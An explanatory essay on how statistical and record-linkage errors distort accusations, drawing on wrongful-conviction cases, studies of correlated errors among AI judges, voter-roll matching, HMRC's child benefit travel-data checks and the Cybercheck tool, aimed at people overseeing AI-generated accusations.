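The Court of Appeal overturned the convictions in 2003, after it emerged that a pathologist had withheld test results suggesting that the younger boy died naturally. The judges added that the jury should never have heard the statistics as they were presented. Clark had spent more than three years in prison, and she died in 2007.

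### Lucia de Berk

Dutch police arrested the nurse Lucia de Berk in 2001, after a baby died unexpectedly at a children's hospital in The Hague. She received a life sentence, but a court declared her innocent in 2010, as Gill, Fenton and Lagnado (2021) recount in *Statistical issues in Serial Killer Nurse cases*.

At the trial of the nurse Lucia de Berk, an expert put the chance that an innocent nurse would be present at so many suspicious incidents at 1 in 342 million. De Berk had worked 142 of 1,029 shifts on the children's ward, and all eight suspicious incidents there happened during her shifts. If incidents fell on shifts at random, the chance of this would be about 1 in 9 million. The expert multiplied that probability by 27, the number of nurses on the ward, because any of them might have had such bad luck. He then multiplied the result by similar probabilities for two wards at another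 hospital.

Multiplying the figures for each ward would have been wrong even if the wards were independent. Each figure was the chance of meeting at least as many incidents as de Berk did, and for a nurse with an average record that chance is about one half. Multiplied across 20 wards, it would fall to about 1 in a million, even though the nurse's record was average. The statistician Ronald Fisher's standard method for combining such figures corrects for this, and changes 1 in 342 million to about 1 in 1.6 million.

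Treating the shifts as interchangeable was a bigger error. Some nurses work more nights or care for sicker patients, so incidents cluster in their shifts without any crime. Richard Gill and Piet Groeneboom allowed for these differences and calculated a chance of about 1 in 25.

An appeal court upheld the life sentence in 2004 without relying on the calculation. Once it considered some of the killings proven, however, it accepted weaker evidence for the others. This can be reasonable, because murder is a more plausible explanation for a death if a known murderer was present. But the later charges then add little support to the first ones, and if the first ones fail, the rest weaken too. The charges in an AI accusation that lists a dozen offences may depend on each other in the same way.

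### Evidence selected after the suspect

The count of eight incidents out of eight was itself unreliable. Staff had thought earlier incidents on the ward unremarkable until the baby's death drew attention to de Berk. They then came to see those incidents as suspicious, partly because she had been present. The ward had six deaths in the three years she worked there, and seven in the three years before.

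In most murder trials, somebody has clearly been killed and the court must decide who did it. Green, Gill and colleagues point out in *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (2022), a report for the Royal Statistical Society, that when investigators suspect a nurse or doctor, it may also be uncertain whether anyone was killed. Someone has to decide which deaths are suspicious, and knowing who the suspect is can influence that decision. In *‘In a normal murder case, you actually have a body’* (2023), Gill told Leiden University that investigators who assume there is a murderer may "selectively focus on evidence that supports that assumption".

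Suppose a ward has 30 deaths, all natural, and a nurse works 20% of the shifts. By chance she will be on duty for about six of the deaths. If reviewers who know the roster call half of those six suspicious, but only an eighth of the other 24, they will count three suspicious deaths during her shifts and three during everyone else's, so she will appear to have been present at half of the suspicious deaths. If the reviewers called a death suspicious only when she was on duty, the figure would be 100% whether or not she had killed anyone, so the likelihood ratio would be 1.

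A hospital can avoid this by having people who have not seen the roster classify every death. The same precaution works for an AI search, where someone defines a suspicious event in advance and applies that definition to everyone's records with the names removed.

People disagree about whether something similar happened in the case of Lucy Letby, a former neonatal nurse in England. She is serving 15 whole-life terms for murdering seven babies and attempting to murder seven others. Her convictions stand, and the Court of Appeal refused her permission to appeal in 2024. The Justice Gap, a magazine about law, reported criticism that a chart of her shifts omitted at least 35 other deaths or collapses. However, CBS News' *Some of nurse Lucy Letby's baby killings could have been prevented* reports that the judge who led a public inquiry concluded that some of the killings were preventable. The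 inquiry was set up to examine the circumstances of the killings, not to retry the case. The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which can send cases back to the appeal court, is reviewing the convictions. Hits Radio's *‘One specific aspect’ of Lucy Letby convictions being looked at* reports that the Metropolitan Police opened an investigation into one aspect of the case in August 2026 at the Commission's direction. In November, her lawyers asked for an urgent review, citing concerns about a prosecution expert and alleged failures to disclose evidence, according to IBTimes UK's *Lucy Letby Convictions Face Review Call After Expert Witness Disclosure Concerns* (2026).

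### The same faults in linked records

Suppose a supervisor types the wrong date into a roster. The payroll system imports the roster, the overtime report imports the payroll data, and a manager who reads the report adds a note to the officer's file. An accuser that links these systems will find four records that agree, but all four repeat the supervisor's error. Similarly, two government databases can agree about someone's citizenship because both copied it from the same old form.

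The records may not reveal whether items depend on each other. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, gives the example of two matching reports from sources that are each right 70% of the time, on a question where either answer was equally likely beforehand. The probability that the reports are right is still 70% if the second is a copy of the first, but about 84% if the sources are independent. The reports can be word for word the same in both cases, so no method that looks only at their content can always give the right answer.

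Bara also tested this with a small language model that read short memos and estimated the revenue of invented companies. Software combined the estimates as if they were independent and calculated a range that should have contained the true revenue 95% of the time. The range contained it 94% of the time with one estimate, but only 26% of the time with 32 estimates from the same memo, because the range was far too narrow. With 16 estimates, the range contained the true revenue 93% of the time when each estimate came from a separate memo and 40% of the time when all came from one memo.

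Grouping reports that look alike did not reliably show how many sources they came from. When Bara changed only the wording of the explanations, the grouping software's count of sources changed by about 1.4, but the count barely changed when the true number rose from one to four. An overseer should therefore trace each item to the original entry rather than assume that differently worded records come from different sources.

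Choosing a pattern after the search is harder to spot, because the items may all come from separate sources. Suppose an accuser checks 100 independent signs of roster abuse, each of which appears in 40% of guilty files and 10% of innocent ones. A typical innocent officer shows ten of the signs. Each is four times as common in guilty files, so if the accuser reports only those ten, their ratios multiply to about 1,050,000 in favour of guilt. But each sign is missing from 60% of guilty files and 90% of innocent ones, so each missing sign has a ratio of two thirds. When the 90 missing signs are included, the full evidence is nearly 7 billion times more probable if the officer is innocent than if the officer is guilty.

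An overseer should ask what else the accuser checked and what it found. It also helps to test the pattern on new records, for example by checking whether a pattern found in the January to June rosters continues in the July to December rosters. A pattern that continues may still have an innocent cause, such as a team that was understaffed all year.

### Agreement between AI models

If an overseer asks a second AI model to read the same file and it agrees with the accuser, that agreement is not independent confirmation. A false record in the file can mislead both models, and they may also make similar mistakes because of similar training.

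Researchers measure the dependence between models by the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the models always fail together. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked three models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, to judge which of two responses was better. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

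Suppose that two models with similar abilities check accusations, and that each accepts 92% of the true ones and 8% of the false ones. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often both will accept a false one. When the models are equally accurate, it is

*p*<sup>2</sup> + *ρ* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

where *p* is each model's error rate and *ρ* is the correlation. Independent models would both accept 0.64% of false accusations. With a correlation of 0.56, they both accept 4.8%. If the correlation is the same for true accusations, the results for an officer in the invented police force are:

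| Result | Likelihood ratio | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|---|
| One model accepts the accusation | 11.5 | 10% |
| Two models accept it, with independent errors | 132 | 57% |
| Two models accept it, with a correlation of 0.56 | 19 | 16% |

The second model's agreement multiplies the evidence by about 1.6 instead of 11.5. The figure for accusations could be quite different, since comparing two responses is different from investigating a person. Mistakes in the answer key may also exaggerate the correlation, because good judges will all be marked wrong when the key is wrong.

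Adding more models helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families questions about whether one sentence follows from another. A standard formula converts *n* correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective votes = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent voters of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Most of the nine were older models, such as GPT-4o, but by the same formula, the three newer models that Hossain and colleagues tested were worth only 1.4 independent votes.

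*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result for legal questions. When models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Using models from different developers helped little in tests by Gorbett and colleagues, who used classifiers that read a model's internal activity to tell whether it treats a claim as true. Pairing models from different families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims classified as true for both models fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly. Choosing a more accurate checker can matter more than choosing an unrelated one.

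*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tended to share more errors. Hossain and colleagues got more independent errors by mixing leading models with weaker open-weight ones. The correlation between the two groups' errors was only 0.07. But on one dataset, the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models.

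Models do not all fail on the same questions. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), 52 models were tested on 130 graduate-level science questions, and every question was answered correctly by at least one of them. But a correct answer helps an overseer only if they can recognise it. Disagreement is still useful because it shows that at least one model is wrong and which points need checking.

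Running the same model repeatedly gives weaker evidence still. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), Ding analysed runs in which GPT-4.1, now an old model, answered difficult science questions 50 times each. When at least 80% of the runs gave the same answer, that answer was wrong 48% of the time. Repeated runs can show that a model is guessing but can't expose a mistake it makes every time.

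Models should also give their verdicts before they see each other's. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), three agents that debated for twelve rounds were worth 1.02 to 1.07 independent votes, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for agents that reconsidered their answers separately.

Gorbett and colleagues suggest a way to detect errors that two models share without knowing the correct answers. The overseer asks both models, in separate questions, whether a claim is true and whether its opposite is true. If both models accept both statements, they share an error. On three datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and this check alone could prove that at least 2% to 11% were. Passing the check is only weak evidence that the models are right, because it misses cases where both accept the false statement and reject its opposite.

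An independent source of evidence is usually more useful than another reading of the same file. If the accusation depends on roster entries, building-access data could show whether the officer was there, provided that neither system gets its data from the other.

### Bayesian networks

An overseer who suspects that items of evidence depend on each other can show the dependence in a Bayesian network, a diagram with a node for each uncertain fact and arrows that usually run from causes to effects. Each node has a table giving the probability of that fact for every combination of its direct causes, and software combines the tables using Bayes' rule.

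For the two roster signs, the network would have arrows from guilt and from understaffing to both odd entries and long overtime. Suppose that 20% of officers work in understaffed teams. Innocent officers in those teams show each sign 42% of the time, and innocent officers elsewhere show each 2% of the time. Guilty officers show each sign 40% of the time in any team. Once the overseer knows whether the officer is guilty and whether the team is understaffed, the two signs are independent. These numbers produce the understaffing row in the first table of this section, and they also show how much the team matters:

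| What the overseer knows about the team | Likelihood ratio of the two signs | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.5 | 4% |
| It is understaffed | 0.9 | 1% |
| It is not understaffed | 400 | 80% |

The network shows which fact to look up next. A staffing record could settle more here than another dozen suspicious roster entries.

But someone has to supply the probabilities. If innocent officers in properly staffed teams show each sign 5% of the time instead of 2%, the 80% falls to 39%. The number of probabilities needed also grows quickly as items are added. Ten yes-or-no items take ten probabilities for guilty people and ten for innocent people if the items are independent, but 1,023 for each group if the items can depend on each other in any way. A network needs fewer than 1,023 because it leaves out arrows, and someone should be able to defend the assumption behind each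 missing arrow.

Large sets of ordinary records can provide good numbers for innocent people. Numbers for guilty people are scarcer and usually cover only those who were caught. Tracing the records to their origins does not fill this gap. Bara explains that a record of where reports came from shows that they share a source, but not how strongly they depend on each other, and it cannot rule out a common cause that nobody recorded. An AI system can draft a network and suggest probabilities, but the overseer has to check those too.

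If nobody can supply reasonable numbers, the overseer can do the calculation twice, first treating the items as independent and then counting only the strongest item from each group that may share a source. For the ten items at the start of this section, the results are about 99.99% and 39%. Even 39% may be too high, because counting only one of the two roster signs gives a ratio of 4, but for an officer in an understaffed team the pair has a ratio of 0.9, which slightly favours the officer.

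## Checking that the records are right and concern the right person

The calculations so far assumed that every record was true and concerned the accused. Neither assumption is safe when an accuser draws on several databases. Databases seldom share a reliable identity number, so software has to match records using names, birth dates and addresses. Statisticians call this record linkage, and a mistake in it can put one person's acts in another person's file.

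### How software links two records

Linkage starts by choosing candidate pairs, because there are usually too many pairs to compare them all. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (Binette and Steorts, 2020) describes the first computerised attempt, in 1959, when Newcombe and colleagues linked 34,138 Canadian birth records to 114,471 marriage records. That makes about 3.9 billion possible pairs, and their computer could link only ten records a minute, so they compared only records whose surnames had the same phonetic code, as "Ayad" and "Ayot" do. With this shortcut, known as blocking, the software never compares two records that belong together if a clerk misspelled the surname on one of them badly enough to change its code.

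The software then compares each candidate pair field by field. In 1969 Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter worked out the standard theory for this, which needs two probabilities for each field:

- *m* is the probability that the field agrees if the records concern the same person. It falls short of 100% because of typing errors, changes of name and so on.
- *u* is the probability that the field agrees if they concern different people, which measures coincidence.

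Dividing *m* by *u* gives a likelihood ratio for whether two records concern the same person, not for whether someone is guilty. Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to linkage software from the UK Ministry of Justice, uses dates of birth as an example. They might agree for 98% of true matches (*m*) and 0.01% of other pairs (*u*), a ratio of 9,800. If the dates disagree, the ratio is 2% ÷ 99.99%, or about 1/50, which is evidence against a match.

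The software adds up the logarithms of these ratios, so that each extra point doubles the odds:

match weight = log<sub>2</sub>(prior odds) + the sum of log<sub>2</sub>(ratio) for every field

The guide works through one pair of records, and the last column here converts its weights back into odds:

| Field | Match weight | Effect on the odds of a match |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds | −6.67 | 1 to 102 |
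| Forename | +4.74 | × 27 |
| Surname | +6.49 | × 90 |
| Date of birth | −1.97 | ÷ 3.9 |
| City | −1.12 | ÷ 2.2 |
| Email address | +8.00 | × 256 |
| Total | +9.48 | 714 to 1 |

The calculation gives a 99.9% probability that the records concern the same person, even though the date of birth and the city count against a match. But a father and son with the same name who share an email account could produce the same pattern. North Carolina's voter roll contains a 26-year-old "Jr" and a 55-year-old "Sr" whose names are otherwise identical. The calculation also treats the fields as independent, and Binette and Steorts warn that they often are not.

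The prior odds matter as much when matching records as they do when judging guilt. If only one candidate pair in a million were a true match, the same five fields would give a probability of about 7% that the pair matched.

### The threshold and the two kinds of error

Fellegi and Sunter's method links pairs of records that score above an upper threshold, rejects pairs that score below a lower one and leaves those in between for a person to check. It can still link records of different people (a false link) or fail to link records of the same person (a missed link). Raising the upper threshold prevents some false links, but more true matches then need checking or go unlinked.

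The right threshold for linking records depends on how the links will be used. A researcher counting births may accept a few false links because they hardly affect the total. But if an AI accuser later searches the same linked file, any of those false links could lead it to accuse the wrong person. Missed links can also hurt innocent people, because a record that would clear someone may be under another spelling of their name.

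False links are also likely to be more common among accusations than in the linked records as a whole. Suppose a police force links its 10,000 officers to outside employment records, and 1% of the officers' files wrongly include someone else's job. If 20 officers really have an undeclared second job, an AI that accuses everyone whose file shows one will accuse about 120 people and be right about 20 of them. Only about 17% of the accusations will be correct, even though 99% of the files were linked correctly.

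One false link can also create many more. If software links record A to B and B to C, it usually treats all three as records of the same person. *Entity Resolution in Practice* (2026) found that single weak links in large datasets had joined hundreds of unrelated records into one cluster. The remedy was to compare representative records from two groups again before merging the groups, which gave the best results on four of six datasets. An overseer can do something similar by asking for the chain of links between the accused and the most damaging record, and checking the weakest link first.

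### People who share a name and a birthday

American states have matched voter registrations on first name, last name and date of birth to look for people who vote twice. In 2012 the Interstate Crosscheck Program, through which states shared their voter rolls, handled more than 45 million registrations and flagged more than a million.

In a large population, a first name, last name and date of birth often don't identify a single person. Suppose that 200 voters named John Smith were born in 1970. If their birthdays are spread evenly through the year, about 55 of the 19,900 possible pairs will share a date of birth.

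*One Person, One Vote* (Goel, Meredith and colleagues, 2020) used this reasoning to estimate how many people voted twice in the 2012 presidential election. For each name and birth year, the researchers calculated how many pairs of records should share a birthday by chance and subtracted that from the actual number. They also allowed for names that are more common on certain birth dates, such as June for people born in June. Among 104 million vote records, 763,133 pairs had the same name and date of birth, but only about 21,700 of these appeared to be double votes, while the other 97% were pairs of different people. The paper estimated that about one in 4,000 voters nationwide voted twice.

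Even that may be too high, because some of the voting records were wrong. Charles Jeter, a North Carolina state representative, seemed to have voted in both Carolinas in 2004, but his mother had signed the South Carolina poll book beside his old registration instead of her own. Goel and colleagues calculated that clerical mistakes in 1.3% of voting records would explain nearly all the apparent double votes. They compared poll books with electronic records in Philadelphia and found that about 1% of unused registrations had a vote recorded against them. Error rates elsewhere may differ.

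Iowa gave the researchers its Crosscheck matches, with a note of whether the last four digits of the two Social Security numbers agreed. Two different people would share those digits only once in 10,000 times, so they show fairly reliably whether a match is correct. Both numbers were available for about a third of the 2012 pairs:

| Iowa's matches in 2012 | Digits agree (same person) | Digits differ (two people) |
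|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 25,987 | 8,913 |
| Both registrations used to vote | 7 | 1,476 |
| Only the older registration used to vote | 2,542 | 1,678 |

Of the matches, 74% correctly joined two registrations of the same person. But only pairs with a vote under both registrations could support an accusation of double voting, and just 7 of those 1,483 pairs (0.5%) belonged to the same person. This is because someone who moves and leaves an old registration behind hardly ever votes twice, while two different people often both vote. An overseer should therefore ask how many links are correct among the people accused, since accuracy across the whole file can be much higher.

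Acting on correct links could also impede lawful votes. Indiana told local officials to cancel a registration if a matching one in another state had a later date. Where the digits agreed, cancelling the older registration would have impeded 2,542 apparently lawful votes to prevent 7 double votes, or more than 300 for each one. Some of these voters may have moved away and later returned to their old registration. The pairs with known digits may not be typical, but even if double voting were ten times as common among them, the policy would still impede about 36 lawful votes for each double vote it prevented.

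### Language models that link identities

Language models can link records to a person without matching fields. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested this on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had publicly linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed identifying details from a summary of each user's posts, then asked an AI agent with web search to find the person. The agent named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and mostly gave no answer for the rest, so its precision was 90%. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

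In a test on partly redacted interviews with 33 scientists, the agent named 11 people. The researchers judged nine of these names to be correct, though they had no certain way to check. For the other two, parts of the interview contradicted the named person's academic profile.

These figures come from models available in early 2026, and newer ones may do better. But the test was easier than most real searches, because people who link to their LinkedIn profiles are not trying to hide. Lermen and colleagues built a separate system that matched 45% of Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles at 99% precision, but every account in that test had a true match among the candidates. They point out that when a true match is unlikely to exist, most guesses will be wrong.

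Suppose an agent looks for the owners of 1,000 accounts, but only 100 of those owners can be found. If, as in the Hacker News test, it identifies 67% of the owners who can be found and names a wrong person for 7.4% of all the accounts, it will make 67 correct identifications and 74 false ones. Its precision will be about 48%, down from 90% in the test.

Records without a true match were also the weak point of a linker built from language models in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026), which compared it with two standard statistical programs, Splink and fastLink. When no method could use labelled examples to set its threshold, the linker performed best on every benchmark except a set of North Carolina voter records that included people with no match.

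### The UK child benefit case

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants must normally live in the UK, but most do not have to confirm that they still qualify until the child turns 16, so someone who emigrates without telling HMRC can keep receiving payments for years. To find these people, HMRC asked the Home Office to match claimants against its international travel data. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes the results. HMRC staff, not an AI system, decided whether to suspend payments, but the accusation came from linked records that few families could have known about.

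The law required a pilot, which ran from March to December 2024. HMRC sent the Home Office details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants, and the Home Office identified 4,262 who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. HMRC removed 79 of them, for example because they had died or were working abroad for the government. Experienced staff then checked PAYE, the payroll tax system, and cleared another 527 who still seemed to be working in the UK. HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 and asked them for evidence that they lived in the country. It concluded that 61% of them were ineligible.

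Between August and October 2025, HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries in a first full rollout and again suspended payments immediately, this time without checking the payroll data first. By mid-October, claimants, journalists and members of Parliament were complaining, and at the end of the month HMRC stopped opening new enquiries. It brought back a simpler payroll check, let people confirm their eligibility by phone and apologised. By April 2026 it had paid a total of £3,200 in compensation to 51 people.

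The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, compared the two stages:

| Outcome by April 2026 | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Confirmed eligible | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Cleared by payroll data | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Undecided | 0 | 628 (3%) |

Dropping the payroll check meant that 5,327 families lost their payments before anyone looked at evidence that HMRC already had. It does not explain the fall from 54% to 38%, because both percentages include the people whom payroll data cleared.

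HMRC said the figure fell because people could confirm their eligibility by phone, without documents, which made it easier to pass. It added that the simpler payroll check was more generous to claimants. The National Audit Office agreed that the phone calls had probably lowered the standard of evidence. If so, some ineligible people kept their benefit and the true figure is higher than 38%. But HMRC also ended payments to people who never replied, some of whom may have been eligible. The published outcomes don't show how many there were, so neither 54% nor 38% is a reliable measure of precision.

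HMRC estimated that the first rollout still saved £60 million gross, compared with the £128 million it had expected in the first year. It had predicted from the pilot that the exercise would save £366 million over five years and return about £14 for every £1 spent, while government departments usually look for at least £3.

### What event creates each record

The travel data came mainly from details that airlines send to the Home Office before a flight, so an apparent departure could mean only that someone had planned to travel. The UK does not collect border data when people leave, and its arrivals data were not in the system the Home Office used for sharing. One family was flagged after a child had a seizure at the departure gate, according to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*. Others had booked business trips and changed their plans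 without cancelling the outward flight.

HMRC knew about this limitation, and the Home Office had warned it not to rely on the data alone. An overseer can find such problems by asking what someone physically did to create a record, and whether the record would still exist if the alleged act had not happened. Jeter's voting record, for instance, existed because somebody had signed a particular line of a poll book.

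### What a missing record means

The case against these families also depended on there being no record of a return journey. Both the pilot and the first rollout used only flight records, so a family that flew out and came home by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel could appear never to have returned. People in Northern Ireland could fly home to Dublin and cross the land border without leaving any record.

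A missing record is strong evidence only if an innocent person would almost certainly have one. Suppose 1,000 families fly abroad, and 10 emigrate while 990 come home. If a system flags every family with no record of returning, and 5% of those who came home have no such record, it will flag about 50 innocent families along with the 10 emigrants, so only about one flag in six will be right. If half of those who came home have no record, as might happen near a land border, only about one flag in 50 will be right.

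The real figures for Northern Ireland were better than that, but still much worse than elsewhere. HMRC's chief executive wrote to Parliament's Treasury Committee in September 2026 that 744 of the 826 claimants investigated in Northern Ireland (90%) were eligible, compared with about 61% of all claimants whose cases had closed (Marks, 2026). HMRC now leaves out Northern Ireland claimants who travelled to Ireland.

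A record can also seem to be missing because the software failed to link it to the right person. If a woman flies out under her married name and returns on a passport in her maiden name, the database may hold both journeys and still show her as abroad. When a record seems to be missing, an overseer should ask whether the event never happened, nobody recorded it, or the software failed to link it.

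### Whether a cheap source can refute the accusation

Payroll data were useful because employers supply them for a different purpose, so an airline's mistakes do not carry over into them. Someone who still earns a regular UK wage after apparently leaving has probably not emigrated. HMRC staff still had to use judgement, because a company director or an employee of an international firm can be on a UK payroll while living abroad.

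A missing wage record should not count against anyone, because the payroll system does not include self-employed people. The databases in Utah's citizenship review had the same limitation. An overseer can use such a source to remove people from a list of suspects without treating the rest as guilty.

Sometimes the accuser already has evidence that refutes the accusation. In some cases the child was born after the supposed absence, so the absence could not have affected the parent's entitlement at the time. HMRC could have excluded these families by comparing the two dates, and it now does this before contacting anyone.

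### Whether the process in use is the one that was tested

The pilot's 61% figure came from experienced staff checking payroll data for people who had apparently been away during the previous 12 months. Those staff were not available in time for the next stage, so HMRC used temporary workers instead. It also changed the checks, because managers thought the payroll check was too difficult for the temporary workers. Operations, analysis and policy staff agreed the change at a workshop without formally assessing the risks.

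HMRC did not plan the third change and found out about it only after the rollout had begun. The Home Office had searched five years of travel data instead of 12 months. Nobody noticed at first because the share of claimants who matched was about the same as in the pilot. The share of people a system names does not measure how many of them it names correctly.

An internal report still predicted that around 64% of cases would prove ineligible, according to The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*. HMRC could have tested that prediction before expanding the checks. It opened only about 2,000 enquiries in the first seven weeks, then as many as 5,240 a week. Claimants had a month to reply, so if HMRC had waited a little longer, it would have had results from the new process while relatively few families were affected. Checking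 a random sample of the new matches could have given a warning even earlier.

When HMRC restarted in March 2026, it opened 50 enquiries a week and checked every one for quality. It restored the payroll check, added ferry and rail journeys and stopped suspending payments at the outset. By 27 July it had opened almost 4,100 enquiries and closed about 650, finding the person ineligible in almost half of the closed cases. Marks compared this with 39% in the first rollout, but that figure includes people whom the payroll check would now remove in advance. Excluding them raises that figure to about 51%, so the new result does not show that the remaining flags have become more accurate.

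The share of closed cases that were ineligible may also change as more cases close. In the first rollout, it rose from 8% in December 2025 to 41% by February 2026 because HMRC had closed the eligible families' cases first.

Marks expects the total savings to be lower than the £350 million the government announced in 2024. To limit the loss, HMRC is considering whether to search a longer period of travel data again, this time excluding absences from before the claim began. The results since March would not show how accurate that search is, so HMRC would need to test it separately.

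## Asking for an evidence trail short enough to check

An accusation that took a large search to find can be quick to check. An accuser may have to search ten million records to discover that an official took a bribe, because nobody knows beforehand which records matter. Confirming the bribe may take only the record of the payment and one or two others. Similarly, finding a sentence in a long book without an index can take hours, but anyone who has the page number can confirm it in seconds.

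A person can sometimes check an accusation from an AI system that has read far more than they ever could, but only if the accusation rests on a few records and the system provides them.

### Three records or 4,000 signals

Suppose an accuser has searched a council's records and reports that a procurement officer sold a rival's sealed bid to a contractor. About one officer in 1,000 does this sort of thing. The accuser points to three records:

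- The contractor's director paid £8,000 into the officer's bank account (likelihood ratio 200).
- The officer's login opened the rival's bid at 18:12 on the evening before the deadline (likelihood ratio 20).
- An hour later the officer sent the director a message that read "come in under 410" (likelihood ratio 50).

Suppose that each ratio already allows for the other two records. They then multiply to 200,000, and the probability of guilt is 99.5%. The overseer can see what each record contributes by removing it and leaving the other ratios as they are:

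| Record that turns out to be worthless | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|
| None | 99.5% |
| The login | 91% |
| The message | 80% |
| The payment | 50% |

If the council needs to be 95% sure before it acts, all three items are decisive. Checking them might take a day or two, since the bank, the council's IT department and the phone each hold an original. The innocent explanations are also specific enough to check. If the officer says the £8,000 was for a car, the council can check whether the car exists.

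Suppose the accuser makes the same accusation from 4,000 weak signals, such as login times, gaps between meetings and turns of phrase in emails. Each signal appears in the records of 54% of corrupt officers and 50% of honest ones. An honest officer typically shows about 2,000 of them, and this officer shows 2,160. If the signals are independent, each one present multiplies the odds of guilt by 1.08 and each one missing multiplies them by 0.92. The joint likelihood ratio is about 367,000 and the probability of guilt is 99.7%, slightly higher than with the three records.

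Removing any one signal changes the probability of guilt by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so this accusation has no decisive item for an overseer to check. But if honest officers in this job show each signal 52% of the time instead of 50%, that probability falls to 2.4%. An overseer could confirm that all 2,160 signals are in the officer's records and still not know whether the correct rate is 50% or 52%.

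Weak signals can still be useful as leads. Investigators might use them to decide whose bank records to request, and if they find a payment, they have an accusation that people can check, like the one against the Met's volunteer chief. Otherwise, the council has only a score, and it would need to test the accuser on known cases to learn how reliable the score is.

### Why "nobody else fits" has no short proof

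One record is enough to show that a payment exists, but showing that no other payment like it exists requires checking all the records, because one overlooked match would disprove the claim. Accusations often include claims of this second type, such as "nobody else had access" or "no innocent explanation fits". In the earlier example of a bank with 2,000,000 customers, an overseer would have to check every customer's records to confirm that nobody else's fitted the fraud.

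A complete, ordered record can make an absence easy to prove. If a cashier numbers receipts consecutively, receipts 4,107 and 4,108 show that there was no receipt between them. If the council keeps its bids in a locked cabinet and three people have signed for a key, the claim that "nobody else" did it concerns only two other people, and an investigator can talk to both. The overseer then has one question left, which is whether someone could have copied a key.

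Where no such record exists, it helps to make the accuser narrow the claim. A person can check "No other login opened the bid, according to the access log for 1 to 14 March" in an afternoon, while "Nobody else fits" is too broad to check that quickly.

### What the trail should contain

For the three-record accusation, a usable evidence trail might be two pages long, with attachments. It would contain:

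- Frozen copies of the sources. Databases change, so the overseer needs each record as it stood when the accuser read it, with its origin and the time of copying. A hash, which is a short code computed from a file, will show whether anyone has altered the copy since.
- Each step of inference. "The officer's login opened the bid" comes from the log, whereas "the officer opened the bid" is a further step, which fails if a colleague was using the officer's computer.
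- The alternatives considered. For the sale of a car or the colleague at the computer, the trail should name the record that led the accuser to reject it.
- The evidence against. Perhaps the door records show the officer leaving the building at 17:40, half an hour before the login.
- The searches that found nothing. "No earlier payments found" means little if the accuser looked at one of the officer's three bank accounts, so each entry needs the database, the search terms and the dates.

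The last two are the easiest to leave out, and nobody can prove they are complete, because saying there is no other evidence against the accusation is itself a claim about all the records. But writing them down exposes obvious gaps. An official who saw that HMRC had searched a family's travel data but not payroll data would know to check the payroll data next. The accused needs the same trail to answer the accusation, because they may know of a record that the accuser never considered.

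The evidence trail has to be short, with the full search log available to anyone who wants to check further. If an accuser hands over 4,000 pages, the overseer still can't verify the accusation.

### Cybercheck

American police forces have made arrests and won convictions using Cybercheck, a tool that kept no evidence trail short enough to check. The Canadian company Global Intelligence sold it for as little as $309 a case, according to Wired's *This AI Tool Helped Convict People of Murder* (2024). An investigator entered basic details of a crime, and the software returned a report that named a suspect and placed the suspect's "cyber profile" at a specific location and time. A cyber profile is a set of email addresses, phone numbers, aliases and other identifiers that the software attributes to one person.

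The company's founder, Adam Mosher, testified that more than 700 algorithms located these profiles from the wireless networks they had interacted with. He said the algorithms used only public information and needed no human help. In November 2022 he told a court that 345 agencies had run about 24,000 searches.

#### The wrong date

On 2 August 2020, gunmen in Akron, Ohio, fired on a family's car and killed a 20-month-old boy, Tyree Halsell. Police came to suspect Phillip Mendoza, but location data from his phone company and from Google did not place him at the scene. Two years later, a three-page Cybercheck report placed him there, with a stated accuracy of 93.13%.

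Mendoza's lawyer, Donald Malarcik, noticed that the report was about the wrong day. A police employee had apparently entered 20 August instead of 2 August, and Cybercheck had placed Mendoza at the address on 20 August. Cybercheck also produced a second report with the correct date. Everything else was the same, including the wireless devices, the time of day and the 93.13%.

Global Intelligence told Wired that it stood by both reports, and that it was "not uncommon to have the same cyber profile with the same device" in one place on two dates. People do return to places. But for Mendoza to have come back 18 days later, at the same time of night and for the same length of time, would be quite a coincidence. It is easier to believe that the software's answer did not depend on the date. If so, Cybercheck would have placed him there whether or not he was at the shooting, and the report had a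 likelihood ratio of 1. (Testers can enter a wrong date on purpose to find this out.)

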